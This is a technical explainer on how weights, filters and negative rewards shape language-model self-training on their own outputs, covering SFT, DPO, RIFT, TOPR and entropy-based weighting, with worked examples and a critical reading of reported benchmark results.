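# Reweighting noisy self-generated data when language models train on their own outputs

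## How a model trains on its own responses, and what a weight changes

A large language model writes text one piece, or token, at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and drawing from those probabilities. Its developers train it first on a very large body of text and then on prompts paired with responses that show the behaviour they want. Good human-written responses are expensive, so in self-training the model writes the responses itself. These are called *synthetic responses*. An automatic procedure evaluates them, the model trains on the result, and the cycle usually repeats for several rounds. A *target response* is the response that the model should learn to produce, and it usually comes from a dataset that people have approved.

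Many synthetic responses are poor training examples. A developer can discard the bad ones, or keep everything and reweight it by giving each response a number that multiplies its contribution to training, so that a sound response counts more than a doubtful one. Researchers have used the same arithmetic to improve both mathematical reasoning and alignment, the fit between what a model does and what people want from it.

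### The loop

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides a round of self-training into generation, reward and optimisation. In generation, the current model writes one or more responses to each prompt. The reward step evaluates them, for instance by comparing a final answer with a known one, running code, or having another model judge them. Optimisation then updates the model's parameters based on those evaluations, and the updated model writes the responses for the next round.

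The reward step is necessary because the model's responses come without labels marking them as good or bad. This step can filter responses (keep or drop), score them, or rank one above another, and this choice largely determines how the model then trains. The model trains on kept responses by ordinary imitation, on scores by reinforcement learning, and on rankings by preference training.

In mathematics, people need to supply only questions and their final answers. In *Entropy-Based Adaptive Weighting for Self-Training* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the solutions, a program checks whether each one reaches the recorded answer, and those that pass go into the training set.

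Self-training differs from standard reinforcement learning in when the model generates its responses. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Human Data* that reinforcement learning keeps drawing fresh responses from the model as it changes, whereas their method draws a whole round's data from a fixed copy and only then trains. Their approach takes less compute for large models. However, the data stay fixed during a round while the model changes, so a weight that suited the model at the start may suit it less well by the end. Singh and colleagues restart each round from the original base model rather than the previous round's parameters, so errors from one round can reach the next only through the responses.

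### The loss and its weighted form

Imitation of given responses goes by the name of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Write xᵢ for a prompt, yᵢ for the response to it, and π(yᵢ|xᵢ) for the probability that the model gives to the whole response, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Over N examples the SFT loss is

L = (1/N) Σ −log π(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The term −log π is zero when the model is certain to write the response and grows as the response becomes less likely. It is about 0.7 at a probability of one half and about 4.6 at one in a hundred. Training computes the gradient of this loss, which is its slope with respect to every parameter, and moves the parameters a small step in the direction that reduces the loss. The learning rate sets the length of the step.

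The weighted loss puts a number wᵢ ≥ 0 in front of each term:

L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · (−log π(yᵢ|xᵢ))

Since wᵢ does not depend on the parameters, it passes straight through the differentiation:

∇L = (1/N) Σ wᵢ · ∇(−log π(yᵢ|xᵢ))

A weight only scales an example's gradient, without changing its direction. An example with weight 2 contributes as much as if it appeared in the dataset twice, and one with weight 0 contributes nothing. Weighting examples differently changes their relative influence on the summed gradient, and so can change the direction of that sum.

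Some methods compute the weight from the model's own probabilities, so the weight depends on the model's parameters. These methods usually treat the weight as a constant during differentiation, as *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does. Otherwise, training could reduce the loss by shrinking these weights without learning the responses.

Weights usually average one. If every example had weight 3, the balance among them would stay the same, but the gradient would be three times as long, which in plain gradient descent amounts to tripling the learning rate. Wang and colleagues require an average of one for this reason. Dividing every weight by the mean achieves this, so 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 become 0.5, 1 and 1.5. Adam, the optimiser used in most language-model training, cancels a constant factor in the gradient almost entirely, but not a factor that drifts during training. If a weighted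 run beats an unweighted one and the weights averaged 3, the learning rate could also explain the improvement. Some papers, such as *DataFlex* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), write the weighted sum without the 1/N, in which case the equivalent condition is that the weights sum to one.

Filtering is reweighting in which every weight is zero or one. Wu (2026), in *Data Optimization for LLMs*, calls selection a "hard version" of reweighting. The most common filter in self-training is rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (2026) defines formally. This method draws K responses to a problem, keeps those whose final answer is correct, and discards the rest. Singh and colleagues multiply each log-probability by a reward, so when the rewards are 0 and 1, the weighted loss is the same as the filtered loss.

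Normalisation applies to filters too. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Importance Weighting Can Help Large Language Models Self-Improve*, divide their filtered loss by the number of examples kept. If weights average one across the whole dataset, a filter that keeps 80% of the data therefore gives each remaining example a weight of 1.25. A filter saves computation by dropping examples before they enter a training batch, whereas a graded weight, as Liang and colleagues note, takes effect only after the model has computed the example's loss.

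### Three ways for an example to be bad

The obvious defect in self-generated data is a wrong answer. Language models write wrong solutions as fluently as right ones, and training on the wrong ones makes a model more likely to repeat those mistakes in the next round.

Jiang and colleagues argue that even a correct self-generated answer may lie far from the data the model should be learning to match, a gap they call distribution shift. The working may ramble, take a route that no competent person would choose, or mix in another language, and the response will still pass a check on the final answer.

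Finally, a response can be correct and well formed but useless for training, because the model would have written it anyway. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) explains that samples the model has already learned contribute a negligible gradient. Wang and colleagues add that more training on well-understood questions risks overfitting to easy data. An example with no gradient can hardly cause overfitting, but a well-understood question can still produce a gradient, because the model may be sure of the answer and not of the wording. If it is sure that the answer is 54 but spreads its probability over hundreds of ways of saying so, training on any one of them still pushes it towards that phrasing.

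This last defect, unlike a wrong answer, depends on the model as well as the response. Yang and colleagues observe that informative samples become trivial as the model improves, so an example that is useful in round one may teach the model little by round three.

A correctness filter removes only wrong answers, and all the responses that pass it count equally in training. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) notes that SFT on all correct completions "forgoes any quality distinction among them". Graded weights are meant to restore such distinctions.

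### One question, three responses

Take the question: "A baker buys 7 boxes of 12 eggs and uses 30 eggs. How many are left?" The model writes three responses.

- The plain one: "7 × 12 = 84, and 84 − 30 = 54. The answer is 54."
- The counting one: "12, 24, 36, 48, 60, 72, 84. Take away tens: 74, 64, 54. So 54."
- The wrong one: "7 × 12 = 74, and 74 − 30 = 44. The answer is 44."

To keep the sums small, pretend that these are the only responses the model can write, that it gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and that it stores one adjustable score for each. It turns scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total (the softmax function). When the weights average one, a step of gradient descent on the three examples changes the score of response i by the learning rate times

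wᵢ/3 − pᵢ

where pᵢ is its present probability. In other words, each response's share of the total weight acts as a target, and training moves the model's probabilities towards those shares. The table gives each response's weight, with the push on its score in brackets. The filter keeps the two correct responses. The graded scheme starts from raw weights of 1 for the plain response, 0.25 for the counting response and 0 for the wrong one, and divides them by their mean.

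| Response | Probability now | Equal weights | Filter | Graded weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.5 | 1 (−0.17) | 1.5 (0) | 2.4 (+0.30) |
| Counting | 0.2 | 1 (+0.13) | 1.5 (+0.30) | 0.6 (0) |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 1 (+0.03) | 0 (−0.30) | 0 (−0.30) |

Equal weights make the model worse. The plain response loses probability and the wrong one gains a little, because each response appeared once and the model had given the wrong one a probability slightly below a third. The filter makes the wrong response less likely, but all the probability it removes goes to the counting response, which is correct but in a style nobody wants the model to copy. Under the graded weights, the plain response gains probability and the counting response stays where it was. This result depends on the weight of 0.25, which somebody has to supply. If the scheme had confused the two correct responses, it would have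 promoted the wrong style more strongly than the filter did.

Without normalisation, the filter weights would be 1, 1 and 0, and the pushes would be 0, +0.20 and −0.20. These pushes have the same direction as the normalised ones but two thirds of the length.

The example also shows why training on an already learned response changes the model so little. When the model trains on one response alone with weight 1, the push on that response's score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives it. The push is 0.8 for the counting response and 0.02 for a response the model already writes 98 times in 100. A weight of 2 raises the second push only to 0.04.

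Suppose the model writes a thousand responses to the question instead of three. About 500 will be plain, 200 counting and 300 wrong. With equal weights, these shares match the model's existing probabilities, and every push is close to zero. In a real model too, the gradient of log π, averaged over responses drawn from the model's own probabilities, is exactly zero at the first step. Unweighted training on the model's own unfiltered output therefore starts with no systematic direction, only random variation in which responses were sampled. Whatever the model learns comes from the weights, including the zeros and ones a filter assigns.

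### Training on pairs

When the judgement is a comparison, preference training can use it directly. Each example is a prompt with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. In self-training, the two may be a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same problem or, in self-play, a target response and the model's own response to the same prompt.

The standard method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They begin with a familiar goal, to earn as much reward r as possible without straying far from a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. For any given reward, the best compromise has a known formula:

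π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The constant β sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, so it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's. The remaining term in each reward is the *implicit reward*, r̂(x,y) = β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero at the start of training, positive once a response has become more probable, and negative once it has become less probable.

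The *margin* m is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. DPO assumes that a judge picks y⁺ with probability σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model, and trains with the logistic loss

−log σ(m) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

This loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, and falls towards zero as the margin grows. Its gradient for one pair is

−β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻)]

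The bracket raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m), where m is the margin, is a built-in weight. It is 0.5 for a margin of zero, 0.12 for a margin of 2, and 0.88 for a margin of −2, so pairs that the model orders wrongly get the most weight.

The built-in factor is large when the model's ordering of a pair disagrees with the label. If the label is wrong and the model had the order right, the factor therefore pushes the model strongly towards the error. The factor also does not depend on how much better the preferred response is. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) illustrates this with two pairs. In one, the rewards differ greatly and the model gives the correct order a probability of about 50%; in the other, the rewards are nearly equal and the probability is 8%.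 The built-in factors are 0.5 and 0.92, so the pair with nearly equal rewards gets almost twice the weight. To correct this, the paper adds an external weight that is a function of the reward gap.

*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains that the margin can widen because the preferred response has become more likely, because the rejected one has become less likely, or because both have become less likely and the rejected one has fallen further. For example, if the implicit reward falls from 0 to −1 for the preferred response and from 0 to −3 for the rejected one, the margin grows to 2 and the loss drops, even though the model is now less likely to write the preferred response.

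### Weighting a pair, weighting one response, and resampling

An outside weight can enter a pair's loss in two places. Zhou and colleagues put it in front:

w · log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

A weight on a preference pair scales the upward push on y⁺ and the downward push on y⁻ equally, so it sets how much the pair counts relative to other pairs. It doesn't change the objective for the pair, so if the probability of the preferred response is falling during training, it can keep falling.

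Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs*, put a weight α inside the logistic function, on the target response's implicit reward alone:

log(1 + exp(−(α·r̂(x,y⁺) − r̂(x,y⁻))))

The bracket in the gradient becomes α∇log π(y⁺) − ∇log π(y⁻). With α = 2, the term that raises the target response's probability has twice the weight of the term that lowers the other's, which is directly relevant to the problem of both probabilities falling together. But α also changes the margin, and therefore the built-in factor, so it no longer acts as a plain multiplier. When the target's implicit reward is negative, an α above one makes the weighted margin smaller, which strengthens the whole update, including the term that lowers the other response. Normalising these weights to an average of one would not neutralise their effect on step size as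 it does for ordinary example weights.

Resampling serves the same purpose without changing the loss. The developer draws an example six times as often instead of multiplying its gradient by six. Zhou and colleagues derive their pair weight from a hypothetical resampling. They imagine sampling pairs of responses from the current model indefinitely and keeping only those already in the preference dataset. Each pair would then appear in proportion to the product of its two responses' probabilities, and multiplying the pair's loss by that product has the same effect on average.

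Reweighting and resampling give the same expected gradient, but its variance differs. *Why resampling outperforms reweighting for correcting sampling bias with stochastic gradients* (An, Ying and Zhu, 2020) compares the two for a dataset in which one group makes up 10% of the examples but should make up 60%. Reweighting gives that group a weight of 0.6/0.1 = 6 and the rest a weight of 0.4/0.9, about 0.44. Resampling draws the group 60% of the time and gives every example a weight of one. The group's contribution to the mean squared gradient is 0.1 × 6² = 3.6 times its own squared gradient under reweighting, and 0.6 times under resampling. Training with the weights therefore takes many small steps and an occasional large one, and a learning rate that is safe for resampling can be unstable for reweighting. Scaling the weights to average one doesn't prevent this, since these weights already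 do. Resampling has a different drawback, because it shows the model the same few responses repeatedly. In self-training, unlike in An and colleagues' setting, the developer can instead have the model write more responses of the scarce kind, provided that it is able to.

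## Weights set by a reward

The weight of 0.25 on the counting response in the baker example was arbitrary. When every response has a reward, a standard method converts each reward into a weight. This method follows from the same objective as DPO.

### From reward to weight

The quantity to maximise is

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over responses written by the model π. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π_ref) is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over the same responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. Putting both terms under one average gives

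J(π) = −β · E_π[log π(y|x) − log(π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β))]

Dividing π_ref · exp(r/β) by Z(x), its sum over all possible responses, gives the formula from which DPO starts, here called π*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) does not depend on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is π* itself.

Mu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DRIFT*, use this identity to replace reinforcement learning with weighted SFT. KL(π ‖ π*) is an average over responses from the model in training, so each step needs fresh responses. They therefore swap the two arguments. KL(π* ‖ π) is an average over π*, which stays fixed, and minimising it means maximising the average of log π(y|x) over responses from π*. Nobody can sample from π* directly, but responses from the reference model can stand in for them if each one carries an *importance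 weight*, the ratio of its probability under the wanted distribution to its probability under the one it came from. The reference probabilities cancel:

w(x,y) = π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) = exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Mu and colleagues estimate Z(x) by averaging exp(r/β) over the K responses to a prompt, which makes the weights for each prompt average one.

The swap is exact only if the model can represent π* perfectly. Otherwise the two divergences can have different minima. KL(π* ‖ π) mainly penalises a model for giving low probability to responses that are likely under π*, while KL(π ‖ π*) mainly penalises it for writing responses that are unlikely under π*. Mu and colleagues prove that the difference becomes negligible when the model is already close to π*.

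Suppose a prompt has four responses, with rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −1. The table gives each one's share of the total weight.

| Reward | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| −1 | 0.06 | 0.0003 |

A very large β gives all four responses the same weight, and a very small β keeps only the best one. At β = 0.25, the weighting is already close to filtering out all but the best response, and the gradient is about as noisy as one from 1.3 equally weighted responses.

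All these weights are positive, even for the response with a reward of −1. A response with a positive weight can still become less likely, because the probabilities must add up to one. In the baker example, the model gives the plain, counting and wrong responses probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, π* gives them 0.62, 0.25 and 0.14 at β = 1, and 0.71, 0.28 and 0.01 at β = 0.25. The plain and counting responses stay in the ratio 5 to 2 whatever β is, because both are correct and the reward depends only on the final answer. If the counting response had a reward of 0.5 instead, its probability at β = 1 would fall to 0.17.

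### Scale, normalisation and repeated rounds

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the weights, because the constant also enters Z(x) and cancels. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a value of β is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the rewards.

Some methods rescale the rewards for each prompt. In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, Padarha (2025) subtracts the mean reward of a prompt's eight responses, divides by their standard deviation, and then exponentiates the result. This gives extra weight to rare successes. For example, if the rewards are 1 and 0 and the temperature, which plays the role of β, is 1, a correct response gets about 7 times the weight of a wrong one when four of the eight are correct. When only one is correct, it gets about 21 times the weight, because the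 standard deviation is smaller.

Mu and colleagues' formula normalises weights within each prompt, so eight wrong responses with equal rewards each get a weight of 1, just as eight correct ones would. At first, training on the wrong responses only adds noise. Padarha drops prompts with no correct response.

Padarha's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 91.5% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 72.9% for ordinary SFT. On MMLU-Pro, a test of broad knowledge, it scored 23.6%, compared with 30.1% for SFT. These results are weak evidence about self-training because the responses came from a larger teacher model. The SFT student also saw only the best response to each question, while the weighted student saw all eight.

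The weights compound over rounds of self-training. If each round's model fits its target exactly and becomes the reference for the next round, the target after n rounds is proportional to π₀ · exp(n·r/β), where π₀ is the original model. Four rounds at β = 1 therefore give the same target as one round at β = 0.25. Any error in the reward compounds in the same way.

Non-negative rewards can also be used directly as weights, without the exponential. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that each round then moves the model towards its own distribution multiplied by the reward. They study bandits, problems with a fixed set of actions and an average reward for each, and compare refreshing the data after every gradient step with taking many steps on the same data. Constant refreshing can be much slower when the best action starts out very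 rare, because the model first shifts towards another good action, which makes the best one even rarer, and then takes a long time to recover. With fixed data, the best action always has the largest weight, so fitting the weighted data closely enough raises its probability. In one simulation, constant refreshing stalled at the second-best action, while taking 512 steps per refresh eventually came close to the best one. The proofs assume unlimited samples and a separate score for each action, so they don't apply directly to language models.

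### Why a negative weight is dangerous

Exponential weights can reduce a wrong response's influence on training to almost nothing, but only a negative weight can make the model less likely to produce it. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Reward Informed Fine-Tuning for this purpose. The obvious method uses the signed reward as the weight in the SFT loss.

With a reward of −0.2, a wrong response contributes 0.2 · log π to the loss, where π is the probability the model gives that response. This term is −0.46 at a probability of one in ten and −1.38 at one in a thousand, and it has no lower limit. The loss on correct responses cannot go below zero. Training can therefore keep reducing the total loss by making a wrong response ever less likely, long after the model has stopped producing it, even if this degrades everything else the model has learned.

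Training adjusts the scores behind the probabilities, and the size of the push on a score is 1 − π, as in the baker example. *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this push never exceeds one. It approaches one as the response's probability falls toward zero, and it doesn't weaken after that. Liu and colleagues describe the problem as an exploding gradient because the slope of log π with respect to π is 1/π, but training doesn't adjust π directly.

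RIFT keeps the logarithm for correct responses and replaces log π with π for wrong ones. A wrong response then contributes 0.2 · π, which stays between 0 and 0.2. Since ∇π = π · ∇log π, the replacement multiplies the negative weight by the response's current probability, so the update weakens as the response becomes less likely.

Liu and colleagues considered a third penalty, −log(1 − π), but rejected it because it becomes infinite as π approaches one. The next table shows how strongly each penalty pushes down the score of a wrong response when the response is treated as a single choice with its own score and the weight has size one.

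| Present probability | log π | π | −log(1 − π) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Liu and colleagues justify their choice partly by saying that it strongly corrects confident errors, but its push on the scores is only 0.09 at a probability of 0.9. The penalty they rejected corrects such errors ten times as strongly, and its push never exceeds one.

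Negative weights also have almost no effect on responses of realistic length if the loss uses the probability of the whole response. If each token in a 300-token response has a probability of 0.9, the whole response has a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and multiplying a negative weight by that number leaves almost nothing. Liu and colleagues write their loss this way and don't explain how they compute it for a long response. Their appendix discusses the penalty in terms of token probabilities, which suggests that the implementation works token by token. If it used the full product, RIFT would amount to training on the correct responses alone. Padarha, who uses a version of −log(1 − π) for wrong answers, avoids the problem by averaging the token probabilities.

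A token-by-token penalty can also penalize correct steps. If a solution is sound for nine lines and wrong in the tenth, the penalty applies to all ten. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RIFT treats each response as a unit and suggest rewards for individual steps to address this.

### RIFT against rejection sampling

Liu and colleagues took 3,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and 4,000 from a larger collection called NuminaMath. Each model wrote eight solutions per problem. Solutions with a correct final answer received a reward of +1, and those with a wrong one received −0.2. Rejection sampling used only the correct solutions for training, while RIFT used all of them. The scores are percentage accuracies averaged over seven mathematics tests, with eight attempts at each question.

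| Model | Training problems | Before training | Rejection sampling | RIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 22.5 | 25.6 | 37.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH | 29.0 | 45.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 29.5 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | NuminaMath | 22.5 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | NuminaMath | 29.0 | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | NuminaMath | 29.5 | 39.0 | 42.9 |

RIFT is ahead in every row, usually by two to four points. The 11.4-point gain in the first row is an outlier, and seems to come more from a poor result for rejection sampling than from an unusually good one for RIFT. The same 1.5B model reached 35.9 when rejection sampling used NuminaMath problems, although it had fewer correct solutions to learn from (11,235 against 15,941).

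RIFT gives every correct solution a weight of 1, so its gains do not come from distinguishing good correct solutions from mediocre ones. The only new part of the weighting is the −0.2 on wrong solutions. Liu and colleagues also tried three schemes that rescale the rewards according to how the model did on each problem. On the 1.5B model, these averaged between 35.3 and 36.6 over three runs, compared with 37.5 for the constant −0.2.

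The comparison has a serious confound. Rejection sampling ran at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, five times RIFT's 2 × 10⁻⁶, and the two methods used different training software. A high learning rate can damage a model that trains for three passes over its own output. Liu and colleagues report no rejection-sampling run at the lower rate, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from using the wrong solutions.

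The tests may also measure more than reasoning. Before training, the 1.5B model was correct in 66% of its attempts at the MATH training problems but scored only 35.6% on the MATH test. It may have already seen the training problems. It may also have failed to give its test answers in the expected form, in which case part of every method's gain comes from better formatting.

The strength of the penalty made little difference. Rewards of −0.2, −0.5 and −0.8 for wrong solutions gave averages of 37.5, 36.8 and 37.2, with standard deviations of more than a point. The number of solutions per problem mattered more. The average was 29.3 with two solutions, 31.6 with four, 37.5 with eight and 36.0 with sixteen. Liu and colleagues attribute the rise to a wider variety of reasoning, but eight solutions per problem also mean four times as many training steps as two.

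A second round, in which the RIFT model generated new solutions and trained on them, added 1.2 points. Models that first went through ordinary SFT reached almost the same level after one round of RIFT.

### Tapering the negative weights

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) reach a similar asymmetry in a different way, and their version does not break down for long responses. REINFORCE is the classic reinforcement-learning rule that multiplies each response's gradient by its reward, and it assumes that the responses come from the current model. "Off-policy" means that they come from a different model, which here is the model as it was at the start of the round. Le Roux and colleagues write that model's probabilities as μ.

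Let u = π/μ be the ratio of a response's present probability to its original one. The current model's expected reward is then the average of u · r over the old responses. For every positive u,

u ≥ 1 + log u

with equality only at u = 1. When the reward is positive, replacing u with 1 + log u gives a quantity that never exceeds the true expected reward, so training pushes up a floor beneath it. This is why weighted SFT on good responses is safe. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, derive the same result for ordinary SFT and note that the floor becomes looser as the model moves away from the one that supplied the data.

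A negative reward reverses the inequality. If a wrong response with a reward of −1 becomes a tenth as likely as it was, its true contribution is −0.1 and can never exceed 0. The logarithmic version gives +1.3 and keeps rising as the response gets rarer, so it overstates how much the model has improved.

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE (TOPR) therefore uses the logarithm for correct responses and the ratio itself for wrong ones. A correct response keeps its full weight r. A wrong one gets

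r · min(π/μ, 1)

At the start of a round the ratio is 1 and the penalty has full strength. When the response is half as likely as before, the penalty is half as strong. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the multiplier on wrong responses has to taper to zero, because any positive floor makes the objective unbounded again.

RIFT's penalty is the same expression without the division by μ. Dividing by μ makes the taper usable for long responses, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities need not be tiny. But the ratio is still a product over tokens, so the penalty on a long response can fade quickly. If each of 300 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the ratio falls to 0.05.

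The experiments used Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 16 solutions to each GSM8K training question and rewards of +1 and −1. Plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, with most of its output degenerate by the end. TOPR kept improving and finished well above DPO. Training on the correct solutions alone was stable but reached much lower accuracy. Part of TOPR's advantage again comes from formatting, because it sharply reduced the share of outputs with no recognisable final answer.

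Common safeguards, such as a limit on gradient size, can hide the instability. Le Roux and colleagues found that untruncated importance weights, which use π/μ for all responses without a cap, performed as well as TOPR under the default limit. They then raised the limit a hundredfold and set the share of wrong examples to 60%. Under these conditions, training with untruncated weights increased the share of malformed solutions from 12% to 31%, while training with TOPR still improved the model.

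### How much weight wrong responses should have

With rewards of +1 and −1, subtracting a constant c, called the baseline, gives correct responses a weight of 1 − c and wrong ones a weight of −(1 + c). Le Roux and colleagues use this to vary the balance without changing the data. If a share p of the responses is correct, the correct ones' share of the total weight, ignoring signs, is

p(1 − c) / (1 + (1 − 2p)c)

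If half the responses in a dataset are correct, c = 0.7 gives each correct response a weight of 0.3 and each wrong one −1.7, so the correct responses have 15% of the total absolute weight. At c = −1, the wrong responses have a weight of zero.

Accuracy on GSM8K peaked when correct responses had 10–20% of the weight, and fell markedly once they had more than half. The peak was in the same place whether 10% or 50% of the responses in the dataset were correct. In the half-correct dataset, the total size of the weights and the number of examples are the same at every baseline, so a hidden change in step size is unlikely to explain the results. These results are better evidence than RIFT's that wrong responses are useful in training.

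Work on untapered weights instead supports a low baseline, which favours correct responses. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* sets each weight to the reward r minus an adjustable baseline V, and proves that the model improves when V is no higher than the expected reward. If half the responses in a group are correct, and the reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, the formulas in *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) give them weights of +0.5 and −0.5 when the baseline is the group's mean reward, and +0.6 and −0.4 when it is 0.1 lower. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that lowering the baseline amounts to adding a term that imitates all the older model's responses, right or wrong, which keeps the model near its starting point. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) interprets the lower baseline as pessimism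 about the reward, which guards against overestimating it.

The two recommendations are compatible, because TOPR's negative weights fade and the untapered ones don't. A method with a taper can therefore start with heavy penalties. RIFT also has a taper, but its weights stayed far from the balance that worked well for TOPR. With 15,941 correct solutions weighted at +1 and 8,059 wrong ones at −0.2, the correct ones had 91% of the total weight, and even a penalty of −0.8 would have left them with 71%. The similar results for the three penalties therefore don't rule out a benefit from much heavier ones.

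Huo and colleagues examine what happens when training repeatedly uses the same negative examples. For each token choice, they compare the total negative weight with the total positive weight. If the negative total is at least as large, training has no stable resting point. If it is smaller, there may be one. Suppose the negative total is half the positive one, and a particular token makes up 60% of the positive weight and 90% of the negative weight. The token's probability then settles at (0.6 − 0.5 × 0.9)/0.5 = 0.3. A token that appears only in wrong responses would need a probability below zero to settle, so training keeps pushing its probability down. To address this, they keep a negative weight at full strength until the response is sufficiently improbable under the current model, then shrink the weight exponentially. TOPR's penalty, in contrast, starts to weaken as soon as the response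 becomes less likely than it was at the start of the round.

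## Weights set by uncertainty or confidence

A weight can depend on how sure a model is, as well as on the response's reward. Published methods disagree about whether greater certainty should raise or lower the weight. Some give more weight to questions on which the model in training is unsure, because it has more to learn from them. Others give more weight to examples on which a judge is sure, because the judge's label is then more likely to be right.

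The two arguments concern different kinds of example. A *difficult* example has a correct label, but the model seldom produces the right response on its own. A *mislabelled* example has a wrong label, such as a faulty solution marked as correct or a preference pair in the wrong order. The model often gives the labelled response a low probability in both cases, which makes the loss high, so distinguishing them also requires information about the label.

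### More weight to uncertain questions

Entropy-Based Adaptive Weighting for Self-Training (EAST) follows the first argument. Wang and colleagues have the model write 128 solutions to each mathematics question and group them by final answer. If a share pⱼ of the solutions gives answer j, the entropy of the question is

h = −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ

It is zero when all the solutions agree and grows as they spread over more answers. The weight of the question is

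w = hᵃ · N / Σhᵃ

where the sum runs over all N training questions, so that the weights average one. The exponent a controls the strength of the effect. At a = 0 every question has the same weight, an exponent above 1 exaggerates the differences in entropy, and a negative one favours the questions on which the model is sure. Wang and colleagues first considered a weight that rises in a straight line with entropy, but such a weight turns negative if its range is too wide.

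Suppose there are only two questions, and the model answers each eight times. On the first, seven solutions give one answer and one gives another. On the second, four solutions give one answer, two give a second, and two give a third.

| Split of answers | Entropy | Weight at a = −1 | Weight at a = 1 | Weight at a = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1 | 0.38 | 1.47 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 4, 2, 2 | 1.04 | 0.53 | 1.47 | 1.91 |

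Even without weights, training favours the uncertain question to some extent. If each final answer is treated as a single choice and the most common answer is correct for both questions, the push towards that answer, 1 − p, is 0.125 for the first question and 0.5 for the second, a ratio of 4. The weights at a = 1 raise that ratio to 11.

EAST also discards a question if all the solutions are wrong, because there is nothing correct to imitate. If all of them are right, the entropy is zero, so the question gets zero weight for any positive a.

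Wang and colleagues tested EAST on two Llama models, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They combined it separately with SFT, DPO and KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from single responses marked good or bad. Each cell below gives percentage accuracy after one round, first without weights and then with EAST.

| Training | 1B, GSM8K | 1B, MATH | 8B, GSM8K | 8B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
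| None | 46.2 | 28.5 | 82.8 | 50.4 |
| SFT | 50.1 → 51.8 | 28.4 → 29.4 | 85.0 → 86.1 | 50.0 → 51.2 |
| DPO | 50.2 → 51.9 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 84.6 → 85.4 | 50.1 → 50.9 |
| KTO | 53.0 → 53.0 | 28.8 → 29.9 | 83.9 → 85.1 | 48.9 → 51.0 |

EAST scores higher than the unweighted runs in eleven of the twelve comparisons and ties in the other, with an average gain of 1.1 points. This gain is weaker evidence for the weighting because Wang and colleagues searched sixteen exponents for EAST, while the unweighted runs had no exponent to tune. For SFT on the 1B model, the reported scores are the highest from that search, at a = 1.5 on GSM8K and a = 3 on MATH. The best of sixteen runs that differ only by chance should score almost 1.8 standard deviations above their average, so some gain would appear even if the weights had no effect.

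With exponents of −0.75 and −1, which give confident questions more weight, the 1B model scored 50.6 and 50.8 on GSM8K, also better than plain SFT. So only about one point of the 1.7-point gain seems to depend on favouring uncertain questions. On MATH, the same exponents gave 28.5 and 28.1, no better than SFT.

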